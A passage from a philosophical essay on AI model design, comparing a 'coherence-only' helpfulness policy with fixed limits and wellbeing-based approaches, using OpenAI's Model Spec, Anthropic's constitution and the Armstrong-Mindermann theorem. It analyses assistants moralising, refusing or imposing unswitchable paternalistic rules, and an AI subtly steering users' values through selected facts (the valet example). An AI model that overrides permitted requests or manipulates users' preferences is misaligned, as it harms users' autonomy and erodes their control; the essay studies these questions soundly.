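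Within the boundaries, OpenAI wants the model to help without moralising. In its example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI approves of a reply that mentions heavy regulation and a competitive market and then sets out a plan, but it counts a reply that begins with ethical questions for the user as a violation. OpenAI explains that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

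A plausible reason to treat the tobacco company differently from the bomb is that selling tobacco is legal and most of the people it kills chose to smoke, although nicotine is addictive and second-hand smoke kills people who didn't choose to smoke. The number of deaths can't be the reason, because smoking kills millions of people a year and home-made bombs kill far fewer. An AI company that separates the two cases on the basis of legality and choice has made a moral judgement about which harms count, though a much smaller one than if it vetted every business plan.

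### Limits from the designer's own values

People who believe in objective values can say that the assistant should refuse Carl because murder is wrong, whatever anyone thinks of it. Someone who accepts Street's view that things are valuable only because people value them has to justify the limits another way.

The simplest basis for fixed limits is the designer's own concern for other people. A designer who wants people to run their own lives can also want to protect the lives of others. Street's theory allows this, because the assistant can refuse to help Carl without claiming anything about his reasons, just as it could refuse to help the grass-counter.

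But the same argument would justify almost any limit. A designer who cares about animals could forbid help with buying meat, and one who cares about profit could forbid help with switching to a competitor. One of the stated aims of OpenAI's Model Spec is to maintain the company's "license to operate" by avoiding legal and reputational harm. A limit adopted for that reason may protect victims, or it may only save the company from embarrassment.

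In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz describes an earlier version of the Model Spec as several specifications in one, with the structure of the chain of command separate from its particular safety rules. The structure doesn't guarantee that the rules will be good. A chain of command that stops Carl could just as effectively stop users from criticising a government.

A designer might promise to forbid only harm to others, as Mill would, but people disagree about whether animals count as others and whether offence counts as harm. When companies compete, users can switch assistants to escape limits they dislike, but Carl's uncle has no say in which assistant Carl uses. If one company drops its limits, the most dangerous users have a reason to switch to its assistant, so competition also weakens the limits that protect everyone else.

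### Limits from an agreement among users

A second approach derives the limits from what users themselves want. Suppose two farmers, Ana and Bo, share a valley, and each could use an assistant to divert the other's water. The table shows their yearly incomes, with Ana's first:

| | Bo gets no help | Bo gets help |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana gets no help** | €10,000, €10,000 | €2,000, €12,000 |
| **Ana gets help** | €12,000, €2,000 | €4,000, €4,000 |

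Whatever Bo does, Ana earns €2,000 more if she diverts his water, and Bo likewise earns €2,000 more if he diverts hers. If an assistant helps them both do this, each ends up with €4,000, but if it refuses them both, each ends up with €10,000. Both farmers therefore have a reason to choose the assistant with the limit, even if neither cares what happens to the other.

Thomas Hobbes used similar reasoning to defend government in *Leviathan* (1651), and David Gauthier used it to defend moral constraints in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Both had to explain why people would keep such an agreement once they could gain by breaking it. An assistant that refuses to help Ana break the agreement makes it easier to keep, because she can't use its help even if she is tempted to.

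But the agreement protects only people who could otherwise do some damage. If Ana lives upstream and Bo can't affect her water, she earns €12,000 without the limit and €10,000 with it, so she has no reason to accept it. Animals and future generations are permanently in Bo's position. The people whom the limits are most needed to stop may also reject them. Caligula, who aims only at others' suffering, would be happy for everyone to have help in harming everyone else.

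One could instead apply John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" from *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and ask which rules people would choose if they didn't know whether they lived upstream or downstream. This would protect Bo, but asking Ana to set aside her advantage assumes that she ought to be fair to him. If she doesn't value fairness, the limit again comes from someone else's values.

So far, the agreement is also hypothetical. OpenAI gathers public feedback on its rules, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has asked people where they disagree with the balance in the new version. But OpenAI says that a broad group of internal teams gives input on changes and that stakeholders from across the company approve the final text. Users who object to a rule have no veto.

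### Limits from the law

Using the law to set the limits has the advantage that the law already exists. Legislatures make it in public, courts interpret it, and it can protect Bo even if he has nothing to bargain with. This approach is also close to Giubilini and Savulescu's own, since they model their filters on rules that liberal societies already enforce. A company that refused only illegal requests could say that it was adding no values of its own.

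However, laws can be terrible. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made it a crime to help people escape from slavery. An assistant that followed it would have refused to help anyone hide a runaway, and would have helped slave-catchers plan their route. Anyone who thinks the assistant should have done the opposite is judging the law by some other standard, and would need to say where that standard comes from.

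Legal limits would also be too strict in some cases and too loose in others. They would stop an assistant from helping a hiker take a harmless short cut across private land where trespassing is illegal, but they would let it help the tobacco company, and the developer in Ruth's father's village if the resort had the right permits. They would vary by country too, so someone planning to open a cannabis shop could get help in Canada but not in Singapore.

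Following the law is itself the designer's decision. If nothing is objectively valuable, a designer has reason to obey a statute only because of things the designer already cares about, such as public order or staying out of prison.

None of the three sources is adequate alone, but they agree on a small set of cases. Nearly every designer, legal system and plausible agreement would rule out helping Carl. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart suggested why in *The Concept of Law* (1961): people generally want to survive and can easily kill one another, so no society lasts long without rules against violence. Hart's explanation relies only on what people want and what they are like, so someone who rejects objective values can accept it. The three sources disagree about meat, tobacco and cannabis, and a company that forbids help with these is much more clearly imposing its own view.

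### Whether the policy is still neutral, minimal and universal

An assistant that refuses Carl isn't neutral between his ends and his uncle's, but neither is an assistant without limits, because it works for Carl. The original policy is neutral only among users, and it ignores everyone else unless a user cares about them.

Rawls's neutrality of aim applies only to permissible ways of life, which he identified using principles of justice. He thought the state should give citizens an equal opportunity to pursue any of them. A coherence-only policy with limits can be neutral in this narrower sense. The assistant refuses certain kinds of help but otherwise doesn't ask whether a user's end is worthwhile. This is easier if the limits concern actions, because an assistant that screens motives has to judge users' ends, including Ruth's wish to beat her rival, before it can help them.

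The policy also remains minimal in how much it corrects users, since refusing Carl doesn't correct him. But with limits, it needs more than its main premise that an assistant should help people by their own standards. It also needs a view about who else matters and which harms to them are serious enough to justify a refusal.

With fixed limits, the assistant no longer helps everyone, though one rule can still apply to everyone unless the limits follow local law. How much this matters depends on the limits. A ban on helping with murder affects very few users' plans, whereas a ban on helping with anything that might harm someone would affect anyone who drives a car. A designer choosing between them would want to know how much harm an assistant's help adds. If the bans cover only harm to other people, neither would give the assistant a reason to refuse Ruth her training plan, because she is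 risking only her own knee.

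## The view that an assistant should also attend to the user's good

Fixed limits protect people like Carl's uncle, but they do nothing for a user who may be harming only himself. Suppose Walter, a widower of 70, asks an assistant to talk with him every evening. It is good company, and over the next year he stops returning his friends' calls. He says he is content and doesn't miss them. He isn't overlooking any means to his ends, his ends don't conflict, and he knows he is talking to a machine. A coherence-only assistant would keep talking to him and wouldn't argue for seeing his friends. Many people think a helpful assistant would do more, and the companies that make Claude and ChatGPT partly agree.

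### Five elements of helpfulness

Anthropic trains its AI model Claude using a document that describes the values and behaviour Claude should have. The document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists five things for Claude to consider when someone gives it a task. The last column compares each with the coherence-only policy.

| Element | Anthropic's example | Coherence-only policy |
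|---|---|---|
| *Immediate desires:* what the person is asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally | Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several | Keeps it |
| *Final goals:* the deeper aims behind the request | Someone fixing one bug wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but need not fix them | Keeps it, by checking the means |
| *Background desiderata:* unstated standards that the answer should meet | The person probably doesn't want to switch programming languages | Keeps it, as a guess about unstated preferences |
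| *Autonomy:* the person's right to decide matters within their own life | Claude may object to a way of fixing the bug but should still try to fix it that way | Keeps it, as deference |
| *Wellbeing:* the person's long-term flourishing | Someone says their boss will fire them unless the code works, and Claude considers whether to address the stress | Drops it, unless the user has made it an end |

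Even a coherence-only assistant has to make assumptions about what Anthropic calls background desiderata, which are standards that people might not mention even if someone asked about their goals. For example, unless it asks, it has to assume that Ruth wants her training plan in a language she can read.

Askell and colleagues also want Claude to give weight to the user's wellbeing, whether or not the user has raised it. They want this concern to come from care for the user, without making Claude paternalistic or dishonest. They regard moralising as disrespectful and want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. For guidance on showing care while respecting that judgement, they point Claude to humanity's "accumulated wisdom" about being a good presence in someone's life. They take this wisdom to be that flattery, manipulation, fostering isolation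 and enabling unhealthy patterns are corrosive, while honesty, encouraging genuine connection and supporting a person's growth show real care. They offer no formula for weighing wellbeing against autonomy, and admit that it is hard to say how much latitude users should get.

In a passage that nearly describes Walter, someone relies on Claude for emotional support, and Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. So Claude would probably keep talking to Walter and sometimes encourage him to ring a friend. It might tell Ruth, without being asked, that it would choose a later race, and then write her plan, so in her case the two approaches differ by little more than that remark.

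Anthropic also believes that training a model in even quite narrow behaviour can change the model's broader picture of itself, which is a reason to distrust narrow rules in general. For example, a model that learned to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't serve the person, might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about people. A critic of the coherence-only policy could similarly worry that a model trained to keep quiet while Walter loses touch with his friends would learn not to care about him. But the model might instead learn to respect his choices, as a doctor can accept a patient's refusal of treatment without being indifferent to the patient. Experiments could show which of these models learn.

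### Pushing back and then giving way

OpenAI's approach is closer to the coherence-only policy. The company's October 2025 Model Spec compares the assistant to a conscientious employee. The assistant may politely push back when a request seems from the context to go against the user's best interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. When instructions are ambiguous, it should assume that users have a weak preference for self-actualisation, kindness, the pursuit of truth and the general flourishing of humanity, unless there is evidence otherwise.

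This is an assumption about what users want, so evidence can overturn it. If Walter says he has no interest in improving himself, the assistant should believe him, whereas someone who thought self-actualisation was good for everybody would still worry about him. A coherence-only assistant could use the same method and treat likely ends as guesses that the user can correct. But it would need a different list, because OpenAI seems to have picked the preferences it would like people to have. A list meant only to predict users' ends would also include comfort, money and the admiration of neighbours, which many people want.

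The Model Spec's section "Highlight possible misalignments" has an example closer to the coherence-only policy. A user who is furious about missing promotions asks for a resignation letter because she is quitting tomorrow. She has previously told the assistant that saving for a home and having a stable income are top priorities. OpenAI wants the assistant to raise these priorities and suggest other paths before drafting anything, and it counts simply writing the letter as a violation. A coherence-only assistant would also point out the conflict, since both ends are hers. But it has little reason to withhold the letter, because she isn't quitting until tomorrow and it could give her the letter and the warning together.

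In another example, a user asks whether it is bad to take fentanyl, a powerful opioid, twice a week. OpenAI approves of a reply that explains the danger of overdose and suggests a doctor or a support group. It rejects one in which the assistant says it can't in good conscience endorse the drug use. Both replies warn the user, but the rejected one also expresses the assistant's disapproval. Because the user asked for an opinion, a coherence-only assistant could give much the same reply as the one OpenAI prefers.

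OpenAI also wants the assistant to know when to stop trying to persuade a user. Once the user who thinks the Earth is flat has rejected the scientific consensus, the assistant should tell him that it isn't there to persuade him. The section is only a guideline, so context can override it.

However, one rule about the user's own good had the highest authority. In "Respect real-world ties", OpenAI forbade the assistant to engage a user in any relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human relationships. Walter couldn't have switched this rule off, however clearly he explained what he wanted. In OpenAI's example, a user feels like giving up on all their friends. The assistant should sympathise, mention that this might leave them feeling even more alone, and suggest talking to someone. It shouldn't encourage the user to rely on the assistant instead. A coherence-only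 assistant wouldn't encourage that either, because that would be steering the user, but it would accept Walter's decision to rely on it.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, most recently in October 2026. Mowshowitz reports that the latest revision removed or reduced material on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity, which OpenAI classed as style guidance. He objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. The new text still includes some idea of the user's good. According to Newsroom America, one of its five values is facilitating human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Walter may not want any of his abilities strengthened, but strengthening them is a much narrower aim than making him flourish. Constantin notes that OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the new text, and Anthropic gives a similar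 warning about Claude, so these documents are better evidence of what the companies want than of how their models would treat Walter.

### Theories of a good life

Whether Walter's evenings are bad for him depends partly on what makes any life go well. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit distinguished three kinds of theory:

- *Hedonistic theories* hold that a good life is a happy one. Walter is content, so he seems to be doing well.
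- *Desire-fulfilment theories* hold that a good life is one in which people get what they want. Walter has what he wants.
- *Objective-list theories* hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. If friendship is on the list, Walter is missing something.

Perfectionism is a related view that bases the good life on human nature. Thomas Hurka, in *Perfectionism* (1993), argued that people live well by developing their bodies and their capacities for theoretical and practical reasoning. This could justify an assistant encouraging Walter to learn Greek in the evenings. But even an assistant certain of Hurka's theory could be unsure what to tell Ruth, because a hard race develops her body and her resolve, while a ruined knee would limit both.

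Adaptive preferences provide perhaps the best argument for an objective standard. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and didn't consider their conditions unhealthy. If they wanted healthy children, a coherence-only assistant could tell them that the water was making the children ill. But if a woman thought her own health didn't matter, and this fitted everything else she believed, the assistant would have no grounds to suggest that she deserved better.

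Peter Railton's "Facts and Values" (1986) contains an influential objection to such standards. Railton thought something can't be good for a person if it would leave him completely cold even when he was rational and aware of it. On this view, if Walter thought clearly about friendship and felt no pull towards it, he wouldn't be missing anything that was good for him. An objective-list theorist can answer that severe depression leaves people cold to nearly everything, yet friends and food are still good for them. Railton could reply that they would care about these things once they recovered, but he couldn't say this about someone who has never cared and isn't ill.

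Even if some things are objectively good, it doesn't follow that an assistant should press them on anyone. Joseph Raz, a perfectionist, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that there are many good lives that no single person could combine, and that running one's own life is part of living well in a modern society. On this view, an assistant that kept pestering Walter would damage one good to promote another. *Positive Alignment*, the 2026 paper on how AI might promote human flourishing, raises the further problem of who may define flourishing. If friendship is good for everyone, somebody still has to decide that it belongs on the assistant's list, and that person could be wrong.

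### Assistants that question people about their values

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers, in "Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement" (2020), proposed a way to improve people's values without choosing the values for them. They objected that an adviser like Giubilini and Savulescu's takes the user's principles as given and works out what follows, which leaves the user with little to do. Their Socratic assistant would instead converse with users, asking for their reasons, supplying facts, clarifying concepts and testing the logic of their arguments. Users would reach their own conclusions.

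A coherence-only assistant would do much of this checking too. The main difference is that Lara and Deckers want people to become better at moral reasoning, which not everyone wants. A Socratic assistant might ask Walter what his friends used to give him that he doesn't get from it, and leave him to do the thinking himself. He might realise that none of his evenings make him laugh any more, or he might answer "nothing" and change the subject.

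But someone has to decide which values the assistant should question. It asks Walter about his friends, but presumably wouldn't ask a sociable user whether she wanted to go out four nights a week. If it questioned only solitary people, it would be favoring company over solitude, even if its questions were open-ended. It could avoid this by questioning everyone about everything, but few users would tolerate that.

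Most of the difficulty disappears if the user consents. Under the coherence-only policy, Walter can ask the assistant to challenge his way of life, and it should then do so as searchingly as Socrates would. The dispute is about whether the assistant may challenge him without being asked.

### The anchoring problem

People often want to be different from how they are. This raises the question of whether a personal adviser should serve them as they are or as they aspire to be, which Lang (2025) calls the "anchoring problem".

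*Guardian Angels* (Gwern 2025) proposes a personal language model that would mostly belong on the first side. It would try to emulate its user's values and preferences, amplifying the user without replacing them. It would learn by continually updating on new material and asking the user questions. An adviser anchored to the user in this way may also preserve what the user is trying to leave behind. Years of Ruth's messages would show that she signs up for races on impulse, and a faithful copy of her might do the same just as she was learning to wait.

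Serving someone's aspirations is different from looking after her wellbeing, because aspirations can be harsher than ordinary desires. Suppose Ruth would like to stop when her knee hurts, but admires runners who never drop out and hopes to become one of them. An assistant that served her aspiration would urge her to keep going, while one that served her present wishes would help her find a way down the mountain.

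The coherence-only policy has a partial answer. If Ruth wants to become someone who never drops out, that is already one of her ends, and so is her wish to stop when it hurts. The assistant should point out the conflict and let her decide, ideally before race day, so it doesn't have to work out which wish reflects who she really is.

This works less well when users don't yet understand what they aspire to. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) discusses people who are trying to acquire a value, such as a student who takes a music class hoping to learn to love classical music. He can't fully explain why the music is worth loving, because learning this is the point of the class. If he asks an assistant for help, it can't just check its suggestions against his taste, since he finds symphonies boring. It has to rely on the judgement of people who already love the music. That brings in an outside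 standard, but the student has asked for one, and he can drop the class. An assistant that enrolled him in such a project because it thought symphonies would be good for him would be imposing a standard he hadn't asked for.

### Whose account of flourishing, and how often it would be wrong

People who favour the coherence-only policy ask where an assistant's idea of flourishing comes from. Anyone who draws on humanity's accumulated wisdom has to select from it, because it includes both advice to keep up with old friends and much praise for hermits. Carthusian monks spend most of the day alone in their cells, and Hindu and Buddhist traditions also honour people who withdraw from society.

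Anthropic's selection is easier to defend where it concerns Claude's own conduct. Hardly any tradition recommends a companion who flatters, manipulates or isolates people, and a coherence-only assistant can avoid all three without taking a view on how anyone should live. Encouraging connection and supporting growth are more contentious because they concern what users do with their lives. For example, a monk may want less connection, and a contented person may not want to grow.

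The companies' authority is also open to question. A doctor has training and a licence, and an old friend has known Walter for 40 years, but an AI company has only his agreement to its terms of service. Defenders of the wellbeing view can answer that nobody needs special authority to ask a man how his friends are. But an assistant needs a better justification the more pressure it applies, so this answer works well for a single question, less well for a weekly reminder, and not at all for a rule that Walter can't switch off.

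The likely error rate supports the same conclusion. Suppose a million users spend their evenings as Walter does, and 50,000 of them would be much better off with more company. Suppose also that the assistant recognises 90% of these people but wrongly suspects 10% of the other 950,000. It would then raise the subject with 45,000 people who need to hear it and 95,000 others, so about two thirds of its remarks would be mistaken.

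That may still be worthwhile if the assistant raises the subject only once. If one in ten of the 45,000 got back in touch with their friends, 4,500 people would benefit greatly, and the assistant would have asked 95,000 mildly irritating questions. If it asked every week for a year, the number of unwanted questions would rise to almost five million. The calculation also depends on knowing who would be better off. Walter reports no loneliness, so a designer can't put him in either group without first deciding whether contentment is enough.

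An assistant that never raised the subject would also make errors, because it would fail all 50,000 people who needed to hear it. A coherence-only assistant can reduce this number, because it may ask about a user's ends as long as it doesn't assume the answer. It could ask Walter once whether staying in touch with his friends matters to him. If he says yes, he has a means-end gap, and the assistant can suggest that he return a call. The two views then differ only about the users who say no.

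### What the user would endorse on reflection

Both companies also appeal to what users would think if they reflected. Askell and colleagues accept forms of reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. In the 2026 Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI wants the model to consider how users might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. Someone might regret sending an angry email, for example. This standard seems to avoid the dispute about flourishing because it relies on the user's own judgment.

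But the result can depend on how the user reflects. After ten minutes' thought in his armchair, Walter might decide that he likes his evenings. After a week of dinners with his friends, he might decide that he had been hiding from life. After another year with the assistant, he might be surer than ever that he was right. A designer who values friendship will think the week of dinners is the fair test, and one who values contentment may prefer the armchair. They would be repeating their original disagreement as one about the proper conditions for reflection.

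Giving Walter every relevant fact and experience wouldn't settle it either. Connie Rosati argued in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) that living very different lives would change a person, so no single point of view may be able to appreciate all those lives fairly. Even if one could, Walter might wonder why he should obey the very different person he would have become. And if reflection adds only facts and logic, someone whose ends are eccentric but fully coherent will endorse them as firmly as before. The standard would then not protect the woman who sincerely thinks her own health doesn't matter.

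Reflection is more useful when the user does it than when the model predicts its result. OpenAI's new text allows the model to raise considerations and help the user think, but not to treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. It also warns that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. A coherence-only assistant could adopt nearly all of this. It could remind the user who wrote the angry email that she needs this client's business, ask whether she would rather wait until morning, and send it if she says no.

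Walter can reflect too, if the assistant asks whether he is happy with how he spends his evenings. Suppose he thinks about it for a week and says yes. His reliance on the assistant is then acceptable by the standard of reflective endorsement. But Anthropic also tells Claude to treat reliance differently when it can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest. Claude could still infer this about Walter after he says yes.

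## Whether an assistant can tell a mistake from an unusual end

Walter told the assistant what he wanted from his evenings. Often an assistant knows little beyond what someone does, and the coherence-only policy still requires it to separate poor means from unusual ends. Suppose Victor plays poker with the same friends every Thursday and loses about €40 a night. He may be trying to win and playing badly, he may like losing, or he may like the company. An assistant that guesses wrong will either miss a mistake or correct a choice that isn't a mistake.

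### Three explanations for one losing habit

Victor's losses come from a situation that arises about eight times a night. There is €40 in the pot, staying in costs him €20, and he wins one hand in four. He always stays in and loses an average of €5 each time (0.25 × €40 − 0.75 × €20 = −€5), while folding would cost him nothing more.

| Why he stays in | How staying in looks to him | What the assistant should do |
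|---|---|---|
| He wants money and thinks he wins half the time | 0.5 × €40 − 0.5 × €20 = €10 gained | Tell him the real odds and suggest folding |
| He enjoys losing and knows the odds | €5 lost, which he prefers to losing nothing | Leave his play alone, or mention that bigger bets would lose more |
| He knows the odds, but being in the hand with his friends is worth €8 to him | €8 − €5 = €3 better than folding | Suggest lower stakes |

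Victor has a false instrumental belief only if he is playing to make money. If he is playing for company, he could join a game with a tenth of the stakes and cut his average loss per hand from €5 to 50 cents. If he followed advice to fold, he would save money but spend the evening watching other people play.

Watching Victor for longer might help. If a friend accidentally revealed a hand worse than Victor's, Victor would stay in if he wanted money and fold if he enjoyed losing. But this test assumes that he reads the cards correctly. He might enjoy losing and stay in because he misjudged the hands.

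### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour. They model a person as a reward function, which scores actions by how much the person wants them, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, reasoning and bias. A planner and a reward function fit the person if together they produce the person's actual behaviour.

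The proof is that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the behaviour anyway. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any goal. Collecting more of it doesn't help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. A machine that picks one of the goals that fit the behaviour and pursues it also takes a large risk, because whatever it does, its conduct is at least half as bad as the worst possible under some reward function.

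When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They find three absurd pairs that are hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. Applied to Victor, they are:

- Victor wants nothing and carries out a fixed routine. The assistant has nothing to correct, because nothing he could do would suit him better.
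- Victor wants, at every moment, to do exactly what he does, and he always succeeds. Again there is nothing to correct.
- Victor wants, at every moment, not to do what he does, and he always fails. Everything he does is a mistake.

An assistant also can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If we negate both the reward function and the planner of the Victor who enjoys losing and reasons well, we get a Victor who wants money and reliably picks the option that earns him least. The two behave identically, and the program describing the second is barely longer, but the assistant should leave the first alone and correct the second.

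Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any reasonable account of a person must be longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which of the person's habits are biases and how strong each bias is. This may be wrong, because if Victor's behaviour comes from his wants and his bad arithmetic, even a long description of those might be the shortest way to generate it. The argument from minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

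People do judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others tend to want and what counts as good reasoning, which they didn't learn from observation alone. They connect this with Hume's point that facts alone never establish what ought to be. An assistant needs similar assumptions, for example that someone who swears after losing was trying to win. Its designers have to supply them or let it learn them from human writing, and either way the assumptions may not suit Victor.

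### What an assumption of rationality hides

In practice, researchers choose an assumption, such as that people maximise some expected reward. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey methods based on this assumption in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. So such methods can be useful despite the theorem, where people mostly know what they are doing.

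But the usual assumption makes repeated mistakes look like preferences. Many of these methods suppose that people choose better options more often, with some random error. If Victor cares only about money, the standard formula gives:

Probability of staying in = e^(−5/σ) ÷ (e^(−5/σ) + 1)

Here σ measures how erratic he is, and the 1 stands for folding, which is worth €0. If σ is €5, he would stay in 27% of the time, and the chance of his doing so ten times running is about two in a million. After a few evenings, an assistant using this method would infer that he values staying in for some reason other than money. That would be correct if he plays because he enjoys the company, but he may have misjudged the odds. The assistant would therefore rarely detect a mistake that someone makes repeatedly, which is the kind most worth correcting.

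An assistant might also examine the reasoning behind a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand that only four tens could beat. Her opponent, Bob, is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win his money and be relying on the probabilities. Or she may be attracted to Bob, believe from his manner that he has the tens, and hope to flatter him by letting him win. Her call is the same either way, but the steps of her reasoning differ. One could read those steps in a computer program, but for a person, someone would first have to work out what the activity in her brain represents.

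### Asking the user

An easier method for a coherence-only assistant is to ask Victor why he plays. Under the theorem, his answer is only more behaviour, which a strange enough planner could also explain. But assuming that people usually mean what they say is far safer than most assumptions about card play. If Victor says he comes for the company, the assistant has good reason to stop talking about odds.

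His answer may still mislead the assistant. He may mention his friends and leave out that he would love to win for once. If he is embarrassed about the money, or if his wife shares the account, he may say he plays for fun. He will probably say yes if the assistant asks whether he would like to win more often, but he may not mention winning if it asks what he enjoys about Thursdays. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews further evidence that asking about a preference can help create it.

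The conversation may also go wrong without anyone noticing. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations, describes a failure called the "silent mismatch". The assistant competently serves a goal the user didn't have, and the reply is plausible enough that neither objects. For example, Victor might ask how to play a pair of nines because he wants a livelier evening, and get sound advice to fold them.

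The assistant can reduce the risk by stating its correction as a conditional: "If you're trying to win money, staying in here loses about €5 a time." This is true whatever Victor wants, and he can ignore it if he plays for the company. Playing his hands for him would be much riskier, because the assistant would have to act on one explanation. So the theorem is a more serious problem for systems that infer goals and pursue them than for a policy of informing people and letting them decide. The drawback is that Victor may hear about odds he already knows.

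### Sorting disagreements by type

Even when users explain themselves, an assistant has to decide what kind of problem it has found. Jain (2026), in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, proposes that assistants keep an explicit record of the premises behind a decision and sort any discrepancy by the type of premise it affects. Each type has its own repair:

| Type of premise | Repair | Victor's case |
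|---|---|---|
| Goals, constraints and priorities | *Reframe:* revise the goals or their order | He wants to save money and also to play for high stakes |
| Causal beliefs | *Investigate:* find a test that would settle the matter | He thinks staying in pays off, so he records the next 50 hands |
| Procedures, including standards of evidence | *Negotiate:* agree on what will count as good enough | He treats one winning night as proof that his method works |

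Jain's example is a physics teacher, Dr. Di, who plans to move a student on once he gets 80% of his routine exercises right. The student scores 85% but can't explain why forces are equal and opposite, or apply the idea to swimming. Dr. Di wants him to understand the physics well enough to use it in new situations, but exercise scores don't measure this. Jain classifies the problem as procedural. The assistant should show her the gap and suggest that the student teach the idea back and solve an unfamiliar problem. When he fails, she changes how she teaches him.

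The goal and causal types correspond roughly to inconsistent ends and false instrumental beliefs. The coherence-only policy has no separate category for standards of evidence, though it needs one. If Victor trusts a winning night more than a calculation, telling him the odds may have no effect until he and the assistant agree on what would change his mind.

But sorting discrepancies doesn't solve the original problem, because a discrepancy's type depends on how someone recorded the premise. If Dr. Di had listed high exercise scores as her goal, the student would have met it and there would be no discrepancy. Likewise, "stay in as often as possible" could go into Victor's record as a goal or as a method of winning. The assistant has to decide which it is before it can choose a repair.

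Jain offers a good rule for when to ask. The assistant should ask only if a different answer would change its advice and the question is worth the interruption. Victor's reasons for playing matter a great deal if he wants a strategy book, but not if he wants a lift to the game. Under Jain's proposal, the system also blocks important actions that rest on unsettled premises, unless the expert overrides the block and the system records the risk. Users keep the final say that the policy gives them, but few people would want such a procedure for a card game. Jain intends it for decisions that are hard to reverse, and presents it as a position to test, without experiments.

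### Corrections that change what people want

So far, the assistant has tried to discover Victor's ends without disturbing them. But suppose it tells him that €40 a week comes to €2,080 a year. He had never added it up, and over the following month he loses interest in the game. The assistant corrected a belief, and one of his ends changed as a result.

Kanwal and Tran think such effects are normal. In earlier research, they found that inaccurate folk theories can shape students' preferences about their education, and that correcting the theories changes the preferences. In their model, a person's circumstances, beliefs and preferences evolve together. Their state at each step depends on their previous state, what the AI does, and how the interaction presents information and options. An assistant that changes Victor's beliefs therefore can't be sure that his preferences will stay the same.

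Kanwal and Tran suggest constraints on this influence. Two of them are particularly relevant to the coherence-only policy:

- *Epistemic integrity:* the system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. Where there is reliable evidence, it may reduce them.
- *Bounded influence:* the system should not move people's preferences too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.

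These constraints can conflict with the policy. Suppose Victor's enthusiasm for Thursdays is 8 out of 10 and would stay there if nobody told him the total, but would fall to 3 if he heard it. If the designer allows a shift of at most 2 points at a time, the assistant must not tell him. Saying nothing satisfies both constraints, since it creates no new error, but the policy requires the assistant to tell him if he has said he is trying to save.

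A different baseline would remove the conflict. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. If the baseline for Victor is an honest friend who would have told him the total anyway, the assistant has caused no extra change by telling him. Whether a true statement counts as too much influence therefore depends on the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that choosing a baseline is a normative decision.

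A defender of the policy can say that Victor changed his own mind after learning a fact, and that the assistant would have gone on helping him play. This is a good answer if the assistant chose the fact fairly. But the fact it chose made him more likely to quit, and it could truthfully have told him instead that €40 is less than many people spend on a night out, which would have made him more likely to continue.

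Stuart Armstrong, who co-authored the theorem about planners, examined such choices in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). Corrigibility here means roughly that an AI helps its user and keeps the user in control. In Armstrong's example, an ageing billionaire asks his valet for the family photo albums while deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire won't have time to look at everything, so the valet can influence the will by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. The valet would do better to choose a representative sample, or to ask what the billionaire wants to judge the grandnephews by.

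The example gets harder when the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. It also gets harder when he wants to give to charity, has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, and asks the valet to teach him. The valet could interest him in administrative costs, animals or global health, and each would fit the values he started with.

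Armstrong accepts that one can list clearly manipulative methods, such as threats and slanted information. But banning those methods would achieve little if an AI could talk anyone into anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. One would have to judge whether the person ended up with the values they ought to have, which requires a standard for their true values. Armstrong asks why an AI that already had such a standard should not pursue those values directly.

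The theorem's formal setting leads to a similar difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI overrides someone's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour serves that function very badly. Applying this definition requires knowing the reward function. The definition also has no neutral starting point, so an AI that fails to make an imperfect reasoner perfectly rational counts as overriding their reward function too. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the definition doesn't yet capture self-determination, which deference is supposed to protect.

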